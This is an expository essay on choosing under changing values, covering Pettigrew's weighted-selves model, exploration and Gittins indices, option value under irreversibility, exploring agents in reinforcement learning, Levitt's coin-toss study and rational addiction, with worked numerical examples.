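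The remaining view Pettigrew argues against is the one true utility solution, which treats values as beliefs about what is objectively valuable. In his example, Effie thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she now values it at 5. By the age of thirty she expects to be 90 per cent sure of one figure or the other, and so to value it at either 8.2 or 1.8. These are equally likely and average 5, so she has already taken her later selves into account, as the Reflection principle requires. She can ignore a later change of opinion if it is irrational, just as she could ignore the beliefs that LSQ produces.

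This account requires a fact about exactly how much better independence is than conformity, or health than education. Pettigrew finds it implausible that such a fact exists for every preference, though he grants that some things are objectively worse than others, as the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's own account treats a person as a group made up of their past, present and later selves. The present self decides on behalf of the group. Each state s now includes how the person's values develop, and each self i in that state has a utility function Uᵢ and a weight αᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights in a state add up to 1, though they may differ from one state to another. The value of an act is

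V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(a, s),

where the first sum covers all the states and the second covers all the selves in each state. The person should take the act with the highest value.

The credences P belong only to the present self. To explain why, Pettigrew uses the example of a person who must decide for a group. If she asks everyone what they believe and then uses her own best estimate of the facts, nobody can complain of unfairness, because they were all trying to find out the truth. But the others can complain if she uses only her own tastes, because they were not trying to have the same tastes as her.

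Suppose someone is offered a drug that will change their values. Their present self has weight w, and their later self has weight 1 − w.

| | Present self's utility | Later self's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Taking the drug | 6 | 15 | 6w + 15(1 − w) |

Taking the drug is worth 15 − 9w, which is more than the 10 from refusing only if w is below 5/9. With equal weights (w = 0.5), taking it is worth 10.5, so the person takes it. If w is 0.6, taking it is worth 9.6, so they refuse.

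A strict maximiser has w equal to 1. It compares 6 with 10 and refuses the drug, and it would still refuse if the later self valued the drug at 15,000. Pettigrew likens this to a dictatorship of the current self, which would never let a person give up their values unless doing so served those same values.

The limit on w changes if the effects are uncertain. Suppose the drug has a 0.8 chance of changing the person's values, and that otherwise the later self also values having taken it at 6. Taking it is then worth 0.8 × (15 − 9w) + 0.2 × 6, or 13.2 − 7.2w, so it is the better choice only if w is below 4/9.

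Age also affects the choice. If we divide the rest of a young person's life into ten periods with equal weights, the present self has a weight of only 0.1, and a drug certain to change their values is worth 14.1. An old person has fewer later selves to satisfy. Past selves may also deserve some weight if the present self benefits from their sacrifices. A pianist whose younger self gave up most weekends to practise might owe that self some consideration before taking a drug that could end his interest in music.

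Pettigrew considers an objection, which he credits to Sarah Moss, that all this is unnecessary because a person's present utilities already reflect everything they care about, including how much they want to consider their other selves. He agrees that the objection would succeed on the constructivist interpretation. But he is a realist, and he distinguishes what someone values at a given time from the utilities they should use to decide.

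The answer to this objection depends on what the 6 in the example includes. If it already includes concern for the later self, the strict maximiser is not being callous, and averaging the 6 with the 15 would count that concern twice. If the 6 leaves that concern out, a maximiser who cares about its future contentment should add it to its utility function before choosing.

### Measuring two selves on one scale

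Doubling a utility function doesn't change what a strict maximiser chooses, but it can change which option comes out ahead when we add up the utilities of several selves. If we double only the changed self's function, the 15 becomes 30, and taking the drug wins whenever w is below 5/6. The example therefore depends on measuring both selves' utilities on the same scale.

Pettigrew reviews several ways to compare the utilities of different selves. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people's utilities by imagining being each of them, but Paul denies that anyone can do this for a self that a transformative experience has greatly changed. We could instead assign 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. But then a man who kept imagining worse tortures would come to value lemon ice cream more and more, only because the outcome set at 0 had become worse.

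It might help to find something that both selves value equally. But even if Aneri says after joining the police that she likes chocolate ice cream exactly as much as before, the total value of a complete outcome in which she eats it has changed, because that outcome also includes her job, which she now values differently.

Pettigrew's solution is to match intervals. Suppose that before taking the drug, the person valued keeping their job 9 units more than losing it, and valued having taken the drug at 6. If the changed self judges that they now value having taken the drug more than before by that same interval, the new value is 15. A second such comparison, about a different outcome, fixes the rest of the scale.

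People can probably judge differences like these more easily than the absolute strength of a desire. But the changed self has to make the comparison from memory, and the person deciding beforehand can only estimate what that self will say. A survey that asks users whether their change was positive doesn't help with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions research on how disabled people judge their own welfare, which suggests that such comparisons are hard.

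### Whether a later self is someone else

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew treats future selves as third parties. Pettigrew's sum is the kind a government might use to balance the wishes of different citizens. But someone wondering whether to have a child is thinking about their own future, and Paul thinks it inappropriate to treat that future as a stranger's.

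Pettigrew accepts much of the comparison. In a 2021 summary, he describes himself as "a corporate entity". He points out that the idea that a person is not one unchanging individual also appears in David Hume's work and, on some interpretations, in the Buddhist doctrine of no-self. He thinks the present self has something like a moral duty to later selves, because its decisions affect them.

This gives the present self a reason to be considerate, but not obviously a self-interested one. The encyclopedia describes a related argument by the philosopher Chan about Pascal's wager, which recommends trying to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest, the believer's eternal happiness would not benefit the unbeliever who made the bet. Likewise, if the young Russian is right about himself,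 the future landowner's contentment will not benefit him. He may still owe the landowner the consideration he owes anyone, but he owes the same to the peasants, who outnumber the landowner.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

If a later self's satisfaction counts, a change may justify itself by creating someone who is pleased with it. A pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people scores as well by his later utility function as it scores badly by his present one, so giving his present function any weight w below one half would favour taking the pill.

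People often use a milder version of this reasoning. For example, someone who doesn't feel like going for a run goes anyway because they will be glad they did. In 2009 the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asked why such reasoning seems sensible in some cases and plainly wrong in others.

Pettigrew gives an example of the second kind. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would still love the child she conceived now and prefer that child to any other she could have had. She can truthfully say that she will be glad she did it, but she should obviously wait.

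Harman argues that a later preference can be entirely reasonable without giving the person any reason to share it now. Deborah's preference will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, but before conception she has no child to love and so lacks that reason to accept the illness. Harman therefore rejects a general principle of desire reflection, on which people should prefer now whatever they reasonably expect to prefer later. This principle is modelled on the Reflection principle for beliefs, but while a later belief deserves trust when it rests on evidence the earlier self lacked, a later desire may rest on an attachment that the choice itself produced. Deborah would have become just as attached to a healthy child.

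The social theorist Jon Elster wrote in the 1980s about adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit what they can get. His example was the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Deborah's love is nothing like the fox's excuse, but her gladness is similarly poor evidence that she chose well, because she would have been glad whichever child she had. The runner's gladness is better evidence if they already value feeling fit and tend to forget how much they value it when they are tired.

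Pettigrew goes further than Harman and thinks the reasoning is faulty even for the run, at least without further premises. It leaves out the present self's utilities, which break the tie in Deborah's case. It also compares how one later self would value both options, when it should compare how each later self would value the option that led to it. Suppose that reading a bleak novel would leave someone valuing that choice at 2 and a frothy one at 1, while reading the frothy novel would leave them valuing it at 9 and the bleak one at 5. They would be glad of either choice, but if they are indifferent beforehand, they should compare the 2 with the 9 and read the frothy novel.

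For the same reason, people can be right to choose something they will later wish they hadn't. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. With the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. With the second, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then eats the chocolate ice cream. Either way the diner will prefer chocolate, but anyone would choose the sorbet menu.

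Bykvist raised a more serious case of this kind in 2006, about someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they had married if they stay single. A rule to avoid regret would not help this person choose. Bykvist concluded that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant, and Pettigrew's formula implies the same. The person should ask how much they would value each life while living it. Regret still counts if it would make one of the lives miserable, because it would then lower the value of that life.

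A psychedelic user who says they are glad they took the drug is comparing their new life with what they now think of the old one. Someone deciding whether to take it needs to know how satisfied that user is compared with similar people who refused. In the example with the table, both later selves could be glad of what they did, but one values the result at 15 and the other at 10.

### Later selves who have moved too far

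An extreme change could seem justified only because the later self would value the result highly. To prevent this, Pettigrew suggests giving later selves less weight the further their values are from the present ones. He expects the lower weight to balance the higher utility.

Whether the person takes the drug depends on how fast the changed self's weight falls as its enthusiasm for the drug grows. Let v be that weight, and d how much more the changed self values having taken the drug than the present self does. Taking the drug is then worth 6 + vd, and refusing is worth 10. If v is 3/d, vd is always 3, so the drug is worth 9 and the person refuses however delighted the later self would be. If v is 1/√d, vd is √d, and the person takes the drug once d is greater than 16. The rule therefore prevents an ecstatic later self from determining the choice only if that self's weight shrinks about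 as fast as its enthusiasm grows.

The philosopher Susanne Burri raises a different problem in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022). She points out that rationality, on Pettigrew's account, requires only that the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew says that some weights are more reasonable than others, but someone who hoped to use the formula to decide what to do must first choose the weights.

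Burri illustrates this with Fernando, one of Pettigrew's characters, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself, because his present values are closest to him. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for her to give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows this, but Fernanda can't judge from closeness of values alone whether a distant self is better or worse than she is.

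A strict maximiser has no weights to choose, but being one would not help Fernanda. She would commit herself to the portraits unless her present utility function gave some value to becoming more generous. However, she may suspect that charity matters more than she can currently feel, and want to find out whether it does.

### Aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people in this position in *Aspiration* (2018). Aspiration, in her sense, is the gradual work of acquiring a value that one so far only partly grasps. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation course because she wants to love classical music, though she can't yet fully appreciate its value. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she will understand properly only later. In the meantime, a grade or the company of friends may help to keep her listening, but she isn't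 there only for the grade.

An aspirant changes her utility function in many small steps rather than a single leap. Suppose listening is now worth 1 to the student, the company is worth 1, and becoming someone who loves music is worth 2. If the effort has a disutility of 3, she gains 1 by attending. Once listening is worth 3 to her, she would attend even without the company. The 2 is a simplification, because on Callard's view the student does not yet fully understand what she is valuing. But a strict maximiser can aspire in this way as long as its present utility function gives the goal some value. Gandhi also changed in small steps when he took one pill after another, but unlike him, the student wanted from the start to end up roughly where her steps were leading.

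In *Epiphanies and aspirations*, Kähönen (2024) applies Callard's idea to psychedelics and argues that lasting changes in values typically involve two stages. The first is an epiphany, the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell's term for an overwhelming experience in which something's value becomes apparent. The second is aspiration, in which the person spends months or years bringing their life into line with that value. Ben Goldsmith, a financier, said ayahuasca left him with a lasting desire to devote his life to environmental causes. The Harvard psychologist Richard Alpert left academia after many psychedelic experiences and became a spiritual teacher under the name Ram Dass. In a study by Belser and colleagues, people with terminal cancer said that psilocybin had helped them remember what mattered most to them, and that they had rearranged their lives accordingly.

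Kähönen uses these cases to illustrate the theory, but they can't show how common the pattern is. They do suggest that "the drug changed my values" is often an incomplete explanation. Alpert and Goldsmith both had histories and values that shaped what they took from the experience, and neither could have acquired a new way of life in an afternoon. The cancer patients seem mostly to have returned to values they already had. A strict maximiser wouldn't object to that, since living by a neglected value is a gain by one's current utility function.

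An epiphany can also be wrong, as Kähönen accepts, and research suggests that people may revise insights from psychedelics less readily than beliefs they reached in an ordinary state of mind. Someone could therefore spend years aspiring to something that was never worth it. They would have time to notice this and stop, but the drug may already have changed the values they use to judge. A financier who has long felt that he should do more for forests can regard ayahuasca as one step in an aspiration he already has. But if he has never cared about forests, then before he drinks it he must treat the possibility of becoming devoted to them as a risk to what he now values.

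## The worth of novelty and the risk of lasting loss

A financier who has never cared about forests may still have a reason to try ayahuasca, because he might find that he wants to take it again. The accountant's retreat was useful for what it could teach her about her career, but an experience can also teach someone whether to repeat it. Decision theorists call this exploration: an agent tries an option of uncertain worth to learn whether to choose it again.

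Suppose a person's usual holiday reliably gives them 10 units of utility a year. A friend suggests a meditation retreat, which they think has a 0.3 chance of giving them 15 every time they go and a 0.7 chance of giving them 5. Its expected utility is 8, so if they had only one holiday left they should spend it in the usual way. With more holidays to come, they can go on the retreat once, repeat it if it gives them 15, and otherwise return to their old habits. The trial costs them 2 on average. In each later year they get 15 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.7, which averages 11.5, a gain of 1.5. Over T years, the trial changes their total by

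−2 + 1.5(T − 1).

This is −0.5 for two years and 1 for three. The trial is therefore worthwhile if they have at least three holidays left, because a good retreat improves every holiday after it and a bad one spoils only one.

For the same reason, they should explore early. With ten holidays left, trying the retreat in the first year gains 11.5, but trying it in the fifth gains only 5.5.

### The Gittins index

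The general form of this choice is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play at each turn. Every pull brings in some money and some information. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats a story from the mathematician Peter Whittle, in which someone asked a well-known researcher what he would say if told that the problem had been solved. He replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved, but the statistician John Gittins had solved an important version of it in the 1970s.

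Gittins's method gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index. The index is the smallest fixed payment per period that would make trying the option no better than taking the payment from the start, if the payment were the only alternative. The agent always chooses the option with the highest index.

For the retreat, let γ be the probability, after each holiday, that there will be another. The index λ is the payment at which the two plans are equal:

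8 + γ/(1 − γ) × (0.3 × 15 + 0.7λ) = λ/(1 − γ), so λ = (8 − 3.5γ)/(1 − 0.7γ).

| Chance of another holiday (γ) | Average number of holidays left | Index of the retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14.8 |

The retreat's average is 8 in every row, but its index passes 10, the value of the usual holiday, when γ is about 0.57. Someone who expects many more holidays should treat the untried retreat almost as if they knew it was good, because they can drop it if it isn't. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved a similar result for options whose payoffs follow a bell curve. For a sufficiently patient agent, an option's index is close to the highest average payoff it could still plausibly have.

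The index also falls as an option becomes more familiar. *Gittens Index* (2019) quotes values from a 1979 paper by Gittins for an agent with a discount factor of 0.75. An option with one win and one loss has an index of 0.62. One with three wins and three losses has also won half the time, but its index is 0.56 because there is less left to discover about it.

An agent that always chooses the trial with the best immediate prospects can go wrong. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with three boxes, where the agent may keep the contents of only one. The first is open and contains 10. For a fee of 1, the agent can open the second, which is equally likely to contain 14 or nothing. For the same fee, it can open the third, which has a one-in-five chance of containing 18 and is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the second, which raises its expected total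 to 11, compared with 10.6 for the third. But if it may open both, starting with the third and opening the second only if the third is empty yields 11.4, while the opposite order yields 11.3. The indices are 13 for the third box and 12 for the second, so Gittins's rule gives the right order. It is better to try the riskier box first because the agent can still fall back on the safer ones.

The rule is the best possible only if the options are independent of one another and an option that the agent doesn't choose stays as it was. Scully and Terenin call the optimality result fragile, though they also describe more complicated problems in which the index still performs well. Mind-altering experiences can easily violate the second condition. If the retreat left the person unable to enjoy their usual holidays, it would change the value of an option they had not chosen. The trial must also be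 a fair test by their present utility function. An addictive drug may bring the user back by creating a craving, even if it did not turn out to be good.

### Novelty as an end

An agent that explores only to learn has a reason to try new things only while it can still learn something useful. In the essay "In Praise of Boredom", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued that people want more novelty than learning alone would justify. MinibearRex (2013) dates the essay to 18 January 2009 in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, a post that reprints the LessWrong wiki's summary of it.

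Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wants only paperclips. At first it would work hard to find better ways to make them. As it found fewer improvements, it would search less and manufacture more, repeating the best method it had found. It would never tire of this method, because it had wanted new methods only to make more paperclips. Evolution may have given people boredom for an equally practical reason, to make them explore, but Yudkowsky thinks people now value a steady supply of new experiences for its own sake.

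This kind of boredom is selective. People want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time, but not with breathing or thinking. Yudkowsky suggests that the novelty people want lies between such extremes, in activities they can still learn from.

Some readers doubted that everyone is like this. Many people are happy to keep doing what has worked, and some play the same racing game thousands of times. Others replied that such players notice small differences that an outsider misses. One reader thought that any efficient agent would show something like boredom while it still had a lot to explore. That may be true, but the paperclip machine and a person who loves novelty behave differently only when the useful discoveries run out. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps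 an organism balance exploring against using what it knows, and that information-seeking may have come to be valued for its own sake through evolution or development.

Some evidence suggests that people value novelty as an end. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate distinguish a psychologically rich life from a happy one and a meaningful one. A rich life contains a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective, and these can be challenging and need not be pleasant. They present evidence that richness, happiness and meaning are related but have different causes, and that a fair number of people in various countries would choose a rich life over the other two. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Oishi and Westgate do not claim that the three are wholly independent, and they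 think the subject needs much more work. Survey answers about an ideal life are also only a rough guide to what people would give up for it.

A strict maximiser who values novelty for its own sake can include that value in the calculation. If the person values a first retreat at 3 simply because it is new, the trial yields a net gain of 1 instead of a net loss of 2, and is worth making even on their last holiday. To check whether they value novelty itself, they can ask whether they would still want the experience if they could never repeat it or use anything they learned from it. If not, they should count only the value of learning.

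As with Nozick's experience machine, a utility-maximiser should also decide whether they want new experiences or only the feeling of newness. A drug that made the same level of a video game fascinating every evening would give them only the feeling.

### When a trial can do lasting harm

A bad retreat has so far cost the person a single holiday. Suppose that it also has a probability r of leaving them at 0 in every later year, whatever they do then, perhaps because it sets off an illness. Their average in later years is now 11.5(1 − r), so the gain for each later year becomes

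11.5(1 − r) − 10 = 1.5 − 11.5r.

The harm takes away their usual holidays as well as anything they gained from exploring, so even a small r matters.

| Probability of lasting harm (r) | Gain for each later year | Holidays needed for the trial to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.925 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 7 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 18 |
| 13% | 0.005 | 402 |
| 14% | −0.11 | Never |

The gain becomes negative when r is a little above 13 per cent, and beyond that point having more years ahead makes the trial worse. The limit depends on how bad the harm is. If the harm left the person at 5 instead of 0, they could accept a risk of up to 23 per cent, and if it left them at −10, only 7 per cent. These figures rest on the example's invented numbers, and someone considering a real drug would need its measured rates of harm.

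Valuing novelty for its own sake doesn't remove the problem. With r at 20 per cent, each later year loses 0.8 on average. A person who values the first retreat at 3 for its newness starts with a gain of 1, which outweighs the expected loss from one later year but not two. Someone with forty years ahead should refuse, especially since lasting harm might also prevent them from trying many other new things.

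The calculation changes again if the risk comes with every visit. Suppose the retreat has turned out to be worth 15, but each visit has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the person at 0 from then on. Over 50 years, going every year gives an expected total of about 592, compared with 500 for the usual holidays. Over 100 years, it gives about 951, compared with 1,000. A long future favours a single risky trial if the chance of harm is small enough, but it counts against repeating the risk every year. In this example, a person with a hundred years ahead would do better to save the retreats for later in life, when they have fewer years to lose.

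### The option value of waiting

Irreversibility also gives a person a reason to delay, even when a change looks good on average. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, worked this out for land decisions with irreversible effects on the environment. Someone who preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but someone who builds on it this year can't restore it later.

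Suppose a medical treatment would permanently change the value of a patient's life from 10 a year to either 16 or 6, with equal probability. In a year, the patient will learn from a study which it would be. For simplicity, suppose the patient counts only the next two years.

| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never have the treatment | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Have it now | 11 | 11 | 22 |
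| Wait for the study, then decide | 10 | 13 | 23 |

Waiting is better than having the treatment now, which is the better of the first two plans. A patient who waits can have the treatment if the study is favourable and stay as they are if it isn't. This gives them an average of 13 in the second year. If they waited but had to decide without the study, they would have the treatment and get 11. The difference of 2 is the option value, and it outweighs the 1 they lose by delaying.

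Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value can never be negative. If N and C are the second-year values of not changing and changing, the option value is

E[max(N, C)] − max(E[N], E[C]) ≥ 0.

As with Good's theorem, the result holds because a person can always ignore what they learn. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It is easy to overlook, and Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages.

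If the patient could reverse the treatment, they should have it at once. They would get 11 in the first year, find out how it suited them, and get 13 in the second, for a total of 24. Trying something is often the best way to learn about it if a person can go back, but otherwise they need to learn about it in some other way first.

According to the OECD, this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The opportunity to learn more is doubtful for the experiences that interest Paul. If the patient could find out how the treatment would suit them only by having it, waiting would yield only 10 + 11 = 21, and they should have it now. Similarly, someone who puts off parenthood until they know what it is like will never become a parent. They can still learn a good deal from other people's lives, so waiting usually has some value, but less than if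 a study could settle the matter.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. A person who postpones having children may become unable to have them, and one who postpones treatment for depression will not get the lost months back. The choice with the most option value is the one that keeps more of the valuable alternatives open, which is not always abstaining.

### An agent that has to try everything

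Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards which actions to take, assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the prospects for exploration are much worse without this assumption.

Their theorem is about agents with a very ambitious guarantee. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is:

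V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1.

Here h is everything that has happened to the agent so far, V* is the value of the best possible policy from that point, and V is the value of the agent's own policy. An agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy this condition, because no policy would do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. They then prove that, for any event, the agent will either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. One such event is the agent's own destruction. They call an agent that could no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because it would have lost most of the powers an advanced agent normally has.

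The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a ledge ten times and has decided never to do so again. There is a possible world that matches everything it has seen, but in which the eleventh jump would bring maximal reward forever. The agent is required to do well in every possible world, including that one, so it has to jump again. The same argument applies after any number of jumps, and to every other plan the agent could carry out in a situation that keeps recurring.

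Suppose each attempt at one of these plans has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The agent's chance of surviving a hundred attempts is at most 37 per cent, and of surviving five hundred, less than 1 per cent. As the attempts continue without end, its chance of survival falls to zero. A similar result holds for agents that come close to the optimum only on average over time.

The theorem is about agents that try everything infinitely often, so it doesn't imply that a particular experiment, such as taking psilocybin once, is dangerous, or that an agent will come to harm within any given time.

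A strict utility-maximiser has not committed to this either. It assigns probabilities to the possible worlds and can ignore one that is unlikely enough. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives nothing until some unknown time and a reward of 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that the reward will never come. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of ¼ to the second action already giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and may miss a larger reward that would have come later.

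One of the three faced this choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. By the standard of expected utility he had nothing to regret, because a tiny chance of flying was not worth a large chance of a fatal fall.

### Smaller trials and other people's experience

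A person who can't accept the risk of a full trial may be able to learn from a smaller one. Suppose the retreat has a 20 per cent risk of lasting harm, above the limit of 13 per cent. A weekend course carries almost no risk and indicates with 80 per cent accuracy whether the full retreat would suit the person. If the weekend goes well, their credence that the retreat would suit them is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. With a risk r of lasting harm, the retreat then gives an average of about 13.2(1 − r) in later years, so they can accept a risk of up to 24 per cent. If the weekend goes badly, they stay with their usual holidays.

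The weekend course must itself be safe. If it is harmless, the plan gains 0.2 for each later year, averaged over both results. A 1 per cent chance that the course leaves the person at 0 would remove about half of that gain, and a 2 per cent chance would remove all of it.

Small trials work only if the small version resembles the large one. A low dose of a drug may show how the body reacts, but not what it is like to lose one's sense of self on a high dose. Looking after a friend's baby for a week is useful practice, but it leaves out the attachment that is supposed to make parenthood worthwhile. The simplest conclusions about option value assume an all-or-nothing choice, but some changes come in degrees. According to economist Michael Hanemann's 1989 paper *Information and the concept of option value*, some of these conclusions need to change when one can choose how far to go.

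Other people's experience can replace part of the trial. If friends with similar tastes persuaded the person that the retreat had an even chance of suiting them, a single visit would be worth 10 on average, the same as their usual holiday, so they would give up nothing on average by trying it. The gain for each later year would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, and the greatest acceptable risk from 13 to 20 per cent. If their friends convinced them that the chance was only 10 per cent, a risk of about 5 per cent would rule the retreat out.

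Cohen and colleagues build an agent called Mentee on this idea. It sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions instead of experimenting for itself, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that, under certain conditions, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulation with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that try everything. But it is only as safe as its mentor. They also suggest that a human mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions merely because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. A novice might therefore learn more by watching what experienced people do than by asking them to list the risks.

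### Whether people explore too little

The calculations show when exploring is worthwhile, but not whether people already do enough of it. The economist Steven Levitt tested something close to this. NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016) describes how he used his website to invite undecided people to toss a virtual coin. Their decisions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change hair colour. One side of the coin meant making the change, and the other meant leaving things as they were. Over about a year, visitors tossed more than 20,000 coins, and Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

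In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) studied people who tossed a coin to help them decide whether to make a change in their lives. They were free to ignore the result, but those whose toss favoured change were roughly a quarter more likely to make one. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, they were also more satisfied with their decision, and happier after six months, than those whose toss favoured staying put.

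The random toss matters because people who choose to change may differ in other ways from those who don't. For example, they may be happier because they have more money or better prospects. The coin divided people by chance, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. If 50 in every 100 people change after heads and 40 in every 100 after tails, heads leads ten more people in every 100 to change. If the heads group is on average 0.2 points happier, and the coin affects happiness only through what people do, the change must have made those ten people happier by an average of 2 points.

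If undecided people forecast their own happiness accurately, neither result of the coin toss should make them happier on average. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes. His volunteers seem to have underestimated how good the change itself would be, which goes beyond failing to appreciate exploration. In the holiday example, by contrast, the person expects the first retreat to be worse than usual and goes because of what it may teach them.

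The finding has several limits. The volunteers had sought out a website that offered to decide for them, and each already thought the change might be a good idea, so they can't represent people who are confident that they should stay as they are. Levitt measured only reported happiness, which is one part of most people's utility functions. People whose changes had gone well may have been more willing to answer the later surveys. The coin may also have affected happiness directly, for instance by giving people an excuse for decisions they would otherwise have blamed themselves for.

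Six months is also too short to reveal many lasting harms, and an average can hide a few people who lost a great deal. If someone can't decide whether to leave a dull job and could find another like it, the experiment is a reason to lean towards leaving. It is much weaker evidence about an experience with a small chance of permanent harm, because such a harm could outweigh a moderate average gain and still be too rare for this kind of survey to detect.

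## Addiction and binding oneself in advance

Someone who tries a drug once to see whether it suits them assumes they will still be free to stop. That assumption may be wrong if the drug is addictive, because trying it can change the preferences that guide their next choice.

In *Rationality in Economics*, the economist Peter Hammond restates a problem he first analysed in 1976. A "potential addict" can decline an addictive activity or begin it, and an agent who begins must later choose between stopping and continuing. At the outset, the agent would most like to begin and then stop, would next prefer to decline, and would least like to become addicted. Once it has begun, however, it would rather continue than stop. Hammond's example is a teenager wondering whether to smoke, who would enjoy smoking for a few years but not for a lifetime.

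Suppose the agent's original utility function assigns 3 to using once and stopping, 2 to abstaining and 0 to addiction. Which of these outcomes the agent reaches depends on how it plans.

| Agent | What it does | Utility it expects | Utility it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Begins, meaning to stop, but continues | 3 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would continue, so abstains | 2 | 2 |
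| Resolute | Begins, then stops because it planned to | 3 | 3 |
| Bound in advance, at cost k | Begins, then stops because it has to | 3 − k | 3 − k |

The naive and sophisticated agents want the same things at the start and differ only in how they predict their own later behaviour. A strict utility-maximiser that predicts this behaviour correctly is sophisticated. If it expects to stop with probability s, it values beginning at 3s and abstaining at 2, so it begins only if s is above two thirds.

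Foresight protects the sophisticated agent from addiction but doesn't get it the outcome it wants most. The agent loses only 1 here, but it can lose far more in longer problems. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) concerns agents that give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Naive ones may abandon a project halfway. Sophisticated ones never start a project they won't finish, but in some cases they collect only a tiny fraction of the best plan's reward.

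The resolute agent does best, and some philosophers think that rationality can require resoluteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates their case with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, but they needn't drink it to be paid. Anyone who expects to change their mind once they have the money can't intend to drink the toxin, and so gets nothing. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that it is rational to be the sort of person who forms the plan, collects the money and drinks.

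Many people find that conclusion hard to accept, and *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. It is a lot to ask of someone who has just started to crave a drug. As with Gandhi's pills, a strict maximiser can't be resolute anyway, so it can get more than 2 only by restricting its later options beforehand. This is worth doing if the cost k is less than 1.

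### Addiction without a change of preferences

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy thought that even strong addictions could be part of a consistent plan. In the model of Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, a person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is how much of the addictive good they are using, y is everything else they consume, and S is a stock built up by past use. In its simplest form, the stock changes at the rate

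dS/dt = c − δS.

Each use adds to the stock of past use, which fades at the rate δ. The person chooses how much to use over time to maximise their lifetime utility, giving later years less weight and staying within their budget. Their preferences never change, because u already describes how much they will enjoy the good at every level of past use.

For a harmful good, a larger stock of past use makes a given amount less satisfying, which is a form of tolerance. It can also increase the difference in satisfaction between using and going without. The good is addictive for a person if using more now leads them to use more later. This happens only if the stock increases their wish to use by more than it increases the future harm they take into account. Becker and Murphy also allow for beneficial addictions, such as jogging or religion for some people, in which past use makes life better.

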